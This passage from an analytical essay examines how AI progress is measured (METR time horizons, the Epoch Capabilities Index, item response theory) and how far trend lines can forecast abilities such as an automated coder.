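A task one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long, and a person with one more unit of ability finishes every task in a tenth of the time. If an AI system's ability grew steadily on this scale, its horizon would grow exponentially.

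Psychologists' studies of response times support part of this account. Times on a given task tend to vary by multiples, and a more able person tends to be faster by a roughly constant factor. METR also found that its own staff did some tasks from its code about ten times as fast as the people it had hired, but this is weaker evidence because the staff already knew the code. If the account is right, a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for people of a certain ability, and might take others one hour or four.

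Progress on METR's tasks can also be plotted as the share of them that a model completes. Lewis estimates that this share rises by about six percentage points each time the horizon doubles. The spacing of the tasks largely explains the figure. They range in length from about one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, and if they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would add 100 / 16.7 ≈ 6 points. A plot of the share completed would therefore show a fairly straight line where METR's chart shows exponential growth.

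Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting their ability scores when people doubt that the horizon is a valid measure. Those scores closely follow the logarithm of METR's horizons, so plotting them would also turn the exponential curve into a nearly straight line.

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do four-hour tasks may be worth twice as much as one limited to two-hour tasks. People might also underestimate exponential progress because they perceive it on a compressed scale, as they do loudness.

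Lewis finds this reply only partly convincing. If ability is proportional to time, a mathematician is many orders of magnitude better at maths than a child learning multiplication. An AI system could then be a hundred times better than the average expert and still be far short of the best. It is also unclear how many hours an average physicist of 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity.

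The economic version of the reply also faces mixed evidence on productivity. Horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of how AI affected programmers' speed found anything from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Time may be a sensible unit for pricing some kinds of work, but that is a narrower claim than saying it measures capability.

### How the link function sets the distances

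The distances between capability levels on the ECI come from its link function. The logistic curve and a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fit the scores about equally well, but they imply different distances. The table shows the gain in capability that each function implies for each rise in score, with the first row set to 1 for both.

| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
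| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 2 | 0.4 |

The last rise is twice as large as the first on the logistic curve and less than half as large on the straight line. In principle, data can show which curve fits better. Chess officials replaced a bell-shaped curve with the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. For AI, scores near 0% and 100% would be the most informative, but they are also the noisiest.

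Lewis considers this choice a fairly minor problem for the ECI. Many benchmarks overlap, so long distances should come out roughly right even if short ones don't. He worries more about the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Epoch AI publishes a chart with a logistic curve fitted to each benchmark's scores, but the data are too sparse to confirm that the curves for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all have the same shape. The index's published intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they are all calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right shape.

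The shared shape matters because benchmark designers build new tests to separate the models of their time. If progress slows but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, models will still climb quickly from low scores to high ones. Scores may rise at the same pace if progress accelerates but each new benchmark covers a wider range. Researchers using item response theory can distinguish these cases only by assuming that every curve has the same shape.

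A less demanding method, Mokken scaling, assumes only that more capable models tend to score higher. Its scale can be stretched or compressed in any way that preserves the models' order, so it ranks the models but doesn't measure the distances between them.

Lewis also discusses a paradox that Michell raised. In a perfectly sharp test, every model above a question's difficulty answers it correctly and every model below it fails. If one model solves the ten easiest questions and another solves only the nine easiest, the first is better, but the results don't show whether the tenth question is slightly or vastly harder than the ninth. The distances in item response theory come from inconsistent answers, such as a model solving a question 27% of the time, so they can't be estimated when the answers are perfectly consistent.

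It seems strange that a better test should destroy a real scale. Lewis answers that the perfectly sharp test may not be better, since a success rate of 27% carries more information than a plain failure. This argument holds only if the model's inconsistency reflects its ability and not unrelated noise in the test.

### What a Rasch model would gain

Another difficulty is that the same gain on the ECI has a different effect on each benchmark, because each has its own slope. A gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success by e^2.1, or about 8, on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only by e^0.8, or about 2, on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

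A Rasch model avoids this by giving every test item the same slope. If that slope is 1, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, on every item. Equal steps in capability then have a meaning that doesn't depend on which item a tester chooses.

Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores come from a model of this kind, though they assumed that METR's tasks share a slope and did not test this. The ECI would be harder to convert because its benchmarks clearly have different slopes. Epoch AI would have to find or build benchmarks with matching slopes. If it discarded every test that didn't fit, a good fit among the rest would be unsurprising, so someone would need to validate the scale on other data.

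Even a successful Rasch scale would measure only the odds of success on test questions. The pupil with six right answers out of ten has odds of 3 to 2, and the pupil with four has odds of 2 to 3. The ratio of these odds is 2.25, but it would be strange to call the first pupil 2.25 times as good at maths. The odds of winning are a better measure of chess players, because winning games is nearly all people mean by being good at chess.

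Lewis illustrates the difference between odds and ability with two job applicants, one of whom is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always choose the better applicant, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. The better applicant's odds are far higher with the first employer, although the applicants' productivity is the same in both cases.

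### The apparent acceleration of 2024

Forecasts depend heavily on whether AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues looked for a change by fitting two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and letting a computer choose where the lines meet. They met in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for calling a change an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

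They tested the method's reliability on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, and this false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered.

A result above the threshold would therefore have been only moderate evidence of an acceleration. Suppose someone gives an acceleration a 50% chance beforehand and assumes that the method never misses a real one. With a false-positive rate of 38%, a positive result raises the probability to 1 / 1.38, or 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag changes for further investigation.

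Later work found similar changes. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth on the public index rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year, though it describes estimates from before 2023 as highly uncertain. METR's time horizon also grew about 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI treats the two findings as consistent, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the index to check METR's result.

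Lewis doubts that they are independent. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Adding these benchmarks may have tilted the general scale towards the new models' strengths. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep without the ECI's penalty on extreme values.

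METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The shortest quarter or so are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the single actions. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a system has to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration when models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

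Other evidence also suggests that the choice of tests affects the result. Meng and colleagues found that models released since September 2024 did better on hard programming problems than their results on easier ones predicted. Adding harder programming tests would therefore raise newer models' scores relative to older models' scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's own version. His best guess is that they differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks.

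Lewis acknowledges that the steeper slopes are not proof. Newer benchmarks may be better at telling models apart, and the formula may have correctly allowed for this. Older benchmarks may also have flatter curves because most recent models score near the top of them. He chose the dividing date for convenience and had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most thorough test of the acceleration so far, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. For each measure, it hid the later results and checked how well each curve predicted them. The ECI, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the results best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as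 fast. The conclusion held when Epoch AI accounted for new models being released more often.

WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Lewis takes this as support, because WeirdML is one benchmark, with no join between old and new tests. Epoch AI instead suggests that developers have not focused on training models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

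Giving models from 2022 to 2026 the same questions could distinguish the two explanations, provided the questions cover a wide range of difficulty and separate models equally well throughout it. The apparent acceleration should disappear if the tests caused it and remain if models really improved faster. Including questions outside coding and mathematics would show how general any acceleration was. Testers can still run many old models, so they could do this without waiting for new ones.

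Researchers could also recalculate the ECI with other link functions, with benchmarks of similar slope, or with only those benchmarks that are older than the models they test. Lewis expects the acceleration to persist under other link functions and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. If it disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it, but its persistence would not prove it real, because the remaining benchmarks could share the same distortion. Splitting the data also adds noise, which alone could hide a real acceleration.

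A tilt towards reasoning isn't necessarily an error, either. If reasoning matters more as AI systems become more capable, a good scale should give it more weight at the top. Test results can't settle whether it does, because that depends on what people mean by capability.

### The example of temperature

Temperature was once in a similar position, and Lewis cites Hasok Chang's history of it, *Inventing Temperature*. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people may want to measure, so early thermometers had floors and ceilings, just as benchmarks do. The two liquids also expand slightly differently, so a mercury and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points disagree in between. Nobody could check which liquid expanded evenly without already having a correct thermometer.

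Scientists escaped this circle gradually. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, reasoning that if the type was good, their readings should at least agree. Air thermometers did better than mercury ones, whose readings varied with the kind of glass. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of ideal heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Better instruments helped scientists improve the theory, which they then used to correct the instruments.

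AI researchers who want to follow this path have some advantages over psychologists. Models don't get tired, and testers can reset them, repeat a test many times, or remove parts of a model to see what changes. The fall in prediction error with training compute is already close to a law. Lewis wonders whether effective compute could play a role like the ideal heat engine's, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a theory in which it does.

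The comparison with temperature is weaker in other ways. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give slightly different readings, but measures of AI differ in the basic shape of progress they show. The model halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is roughly o1-mini on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues and roughly o3 on METR's time horizon. People could also agree that one bath was much hotter than another before thermometers existed, whereas people who use the same AI models disagree about how much the models have improved.

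AI also lacks fixed points like the freezing point of water, which doesn't depend on how thermometers are made. Developers train models with benchmarks in mind, and designers replace benchmarks that models have mastered. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly and comparing models' outputs side by side instead of combining everything into one number. Milestones could eventually serve as fixed points, but they would still give only an order until someone found a rule for dividing the distance between them.

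## What a trend line can predict

A forecaster who extends a trend line predicts the score that AI systems will have on a given date. Most readers of the forecast want to know what those systems will be able to do, and a forecaster can predict the score correctly without knowing that.

### Predicting the score

In chess, extending the trend line gave a better prediction than surveying experts. In 1989, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the world champion, and eleven guessed 2010 or later, according to figures reported by Luke Muehlhauser at MIRI. The median guess fell between 1998 and 2009, after the correct year, 1997, so the typical participant underestimated progress in their own field. Ray Kurzweil extended the trend in 1990 and was almost exactly right. This is only one event, though, and Muehlhauser chose it as an example of a trend that had held.

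In a harder test of their own capability scores, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models' scores up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The models of that year scored slightly higher than the line predicted. They had deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a record in the following year was a reasoning model.

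The trend also held in the months after GPT-5. A line that starts at GPT-5's score in August 2025 and rises about 13 points a year on the public index reaches 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that month and scored 162.5, a difference within the margin of error.

Panels of forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports survey forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

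A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the standard error of the new score is about 12 percentage points. The size of the experts' mistake is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits the institute's earlier research, in which both experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

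The institute's panel came closer on METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened in April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, just short of both forecasts.

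METR's long-run trend has the 50% horizon doubling every 196 days. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate, it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.7 hours by the end of 2026, which is close to the panel's short-term forecasts. It would then reach eight hours in August 2027. But the experts and superforecasters both expected progress to slow down soon. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

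Knowing a subject doesn't seem to help people forecast it much more accurately. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Forecasters can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in 2025. In August 2026 the group estimated that progress had been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it counted.

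Too few forecasts can yet be checked against what happened to judge how reliable any of these methods is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the field's main gaps. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the report, which was produced for the research organisation RAND, and researchers directed and checked the work. The report notes that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year. It is too early to tell which of the two dates was more accurate.

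### From a score to an ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been steady for many years will often continue for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability (*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

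Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of a language model's prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A forecaster may be able to predict when perplexity will fall to 7, but not how well a model at that level will play chess. Developers have to build the model to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares say forecasters also can't predict the level at which an AI system could kill everyone.

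Chess forecasters avoided this problem because the champion and the programs shared a rating scale. Benchmark scales avoid part of it too, because Ho and colleagues' formula predicts a model's score on any benchmark whose difficulty is known. But researchers can't estimate a benchmark's difficulty well until some models start to succeed on it, so the formula is least useful for predicting new abilities.

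Experts can even misjudge the order in which hard problems will be solved. Muehlhauser's essay recounts a lecture from the early 1920s in which the mathematician David Hilbert said that probably everyone present would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that some would see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He expected none of them to see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That proof came a few years later. Fermat's Last Theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

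Even if forecasters knew which abilities AI systems would have, they could disagree about the consequences. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters a set of hypothetical test results and asked what would follow. One question, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, so they would still have considered such an acceleration unlikely. The survey had only 18 participants, which makes it weak evidence of what forecasters in general believe.

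### How long a horizon an automated coder needs

The AI Futures Project ran into the same difficulty when it used METR's chart to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder". It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters extended the trend in time horizons to the length they thought an automated coder would need. They had to choose that length themselves because it isn't marked on METR's chart.

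In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires from three years to one, which is 1.6 doublings shorter. This brings the forecast forward by about seven months if horizons double every 131 days, or about ten if they double every 196 days, even though AI systems are no more capable than before.

Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The shorter requirement can explain only part of the change. The update also lists the switch to METR's newer task set, on which recent growth looks faster, as a reason.

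Kokotajlo argues for a shorter requirement partly because an automated coder doesn't have to manage the longest projects from the start, as long as it improves fast enough to keep its horizon ahead of the tasks it needs to do. A colleague who expected slower progress wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that they did not fully understand this reasoning.

By August 2026 the forecasters considered the choice of horizon one of the method's "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

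Kokotajlo estimates that engineers with AI work twice as fast as they would without it, and that an automated coder would make the work 20 times as fast. In the group's simplest model, the gain (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. To reach the automated coder, it has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until about May 2028.

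The choice of target matters less with this method. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median value in the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. The forecast is much more sensitive to the present speed-up, as the following calculation shows with Kokotajlo's target and doubling time unchanged.

| Present speed-up | Basis | Months until 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 |
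| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains. Better studies could narrow this range, but no study today can show what horizon an automated coder will need.

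The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, speed-ups and revenue all gave roughly the same date. But the same few people estimated the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results as they made their estimates, but acknowledge that they may still have been biased towards the dates they already believed.

### Extending the line to October 2028

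Ho and colleagues extended their trend line three years into the future and predicted a capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. "Weeks" is ambiguous because it could mean calendar weeks of 168 hours or full-time working weeks of about 40 hours.

Their formula, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the score, can show which kind of week they meant. The table applies it to their stated score of 4.4 and to three projected scores, which start from GPT-5's 2.65 and add three years of progress at their slowest, central and fastest rates.

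| Assumption | C in October 2028 | Hours of work | Calendar weeks | 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 units a year | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.55 units a year | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| Stated score | 4.40 | 1,923 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 0.67 units a year | 4.66 | 5,019 | 30 | 125 |

The slowest and fastest rates give the published interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks only if a week means a calendar week of 168 hours. The forecast of 17 weeks is almost certainly in calendar weeks too, so it means 2,856 hours, or about 71 weeks of full-time work. A reader who took it to mean a four-month project would underestimate the work by a factor of about four.

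The central figure is harder to reproduce. A horizon of 17 calendar weeks requires a score of about 4.5, rather than the stated 4.4. The paper's text gives a rise of 1.65 units over the three years and its chart gives 1.8, but neither is quite enough to reach 4.5 from GPT-5's score. A score of 4.4 gives a forecast of about 1,900 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Moving from 4.3 to 4.4 takes only about two months of progress but lengthens the horizon by 45%.

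The 2028 forecast also applies the formula far beyond the data behind it. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours. The forecast is more than 600 times as long, and few year-long jobs are as tidy as METR's tasks. Claude Fable 5's score already corresponds to about 21 hours, which was more than METR could measure reliably until it added longer tasks in November 2026.

Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend. Even the predicted score could be wrong, because slower growth in computing power could flatten the line or AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it.

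### Following outcomes instead of scores

Forecasters can track outcomes that matter to people directly, such as money earned or harm done, instead of choosing a level on an abstract scale. These outcomes have familiar units, but they depend on much more than how capable AI systems are.

The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. Even if two companies sell equally capable models, their revenues diverge when one loses customers to the other.

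Productivity trials measure how much faster particular people do particular work. Suppose AI can do half of an engineer's work instantly and none of the rest. The engineer now works twice as fast, and making the AI better at the half it already does can't increase that speed. A modest advance on the other half could increase it a great deal. Equal gains in productivity can therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

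Prices show what customers pay for a given level of performance. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted list price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the total change came in two months, when new models entered the market, and the adjusted price showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Customers want completed tasks, and a model may use more tokens to finish one. If the price per token falls by 40% but a task takes twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more. Zhu could not establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task, but could not rule one out either, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 that Zhu applied to all the earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu's task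 data covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in their data, too few to test that estimate.

Measuring AI progress by price still requires a capability scale, because prices have to be adjusted for quality. An economist could instead follow the price of one fixed task, but that price would not reflect new abilities, and a task that no earlier model could do has no earlier price for comparison.

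Incident counts measure harm that people have noticed and reported. If the number of users triples while the rate of incidents per user halves, the total rises by 50%, even if the models haven't changed. Better safeguards can also reduce the count while models become more capable of causing harm.

Changes in employment are similarly hard to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have a year or less of experience. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists thought AI would keep the share low, while others cited the wider economy.

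Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events should make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials could recognise the first event without measuring sophistication, but to recognise the second they would need a way to quantify AI research. Waiting for such events leaves little time to prepare, so officials who need several years' notice still have to estimate when the events will happen.
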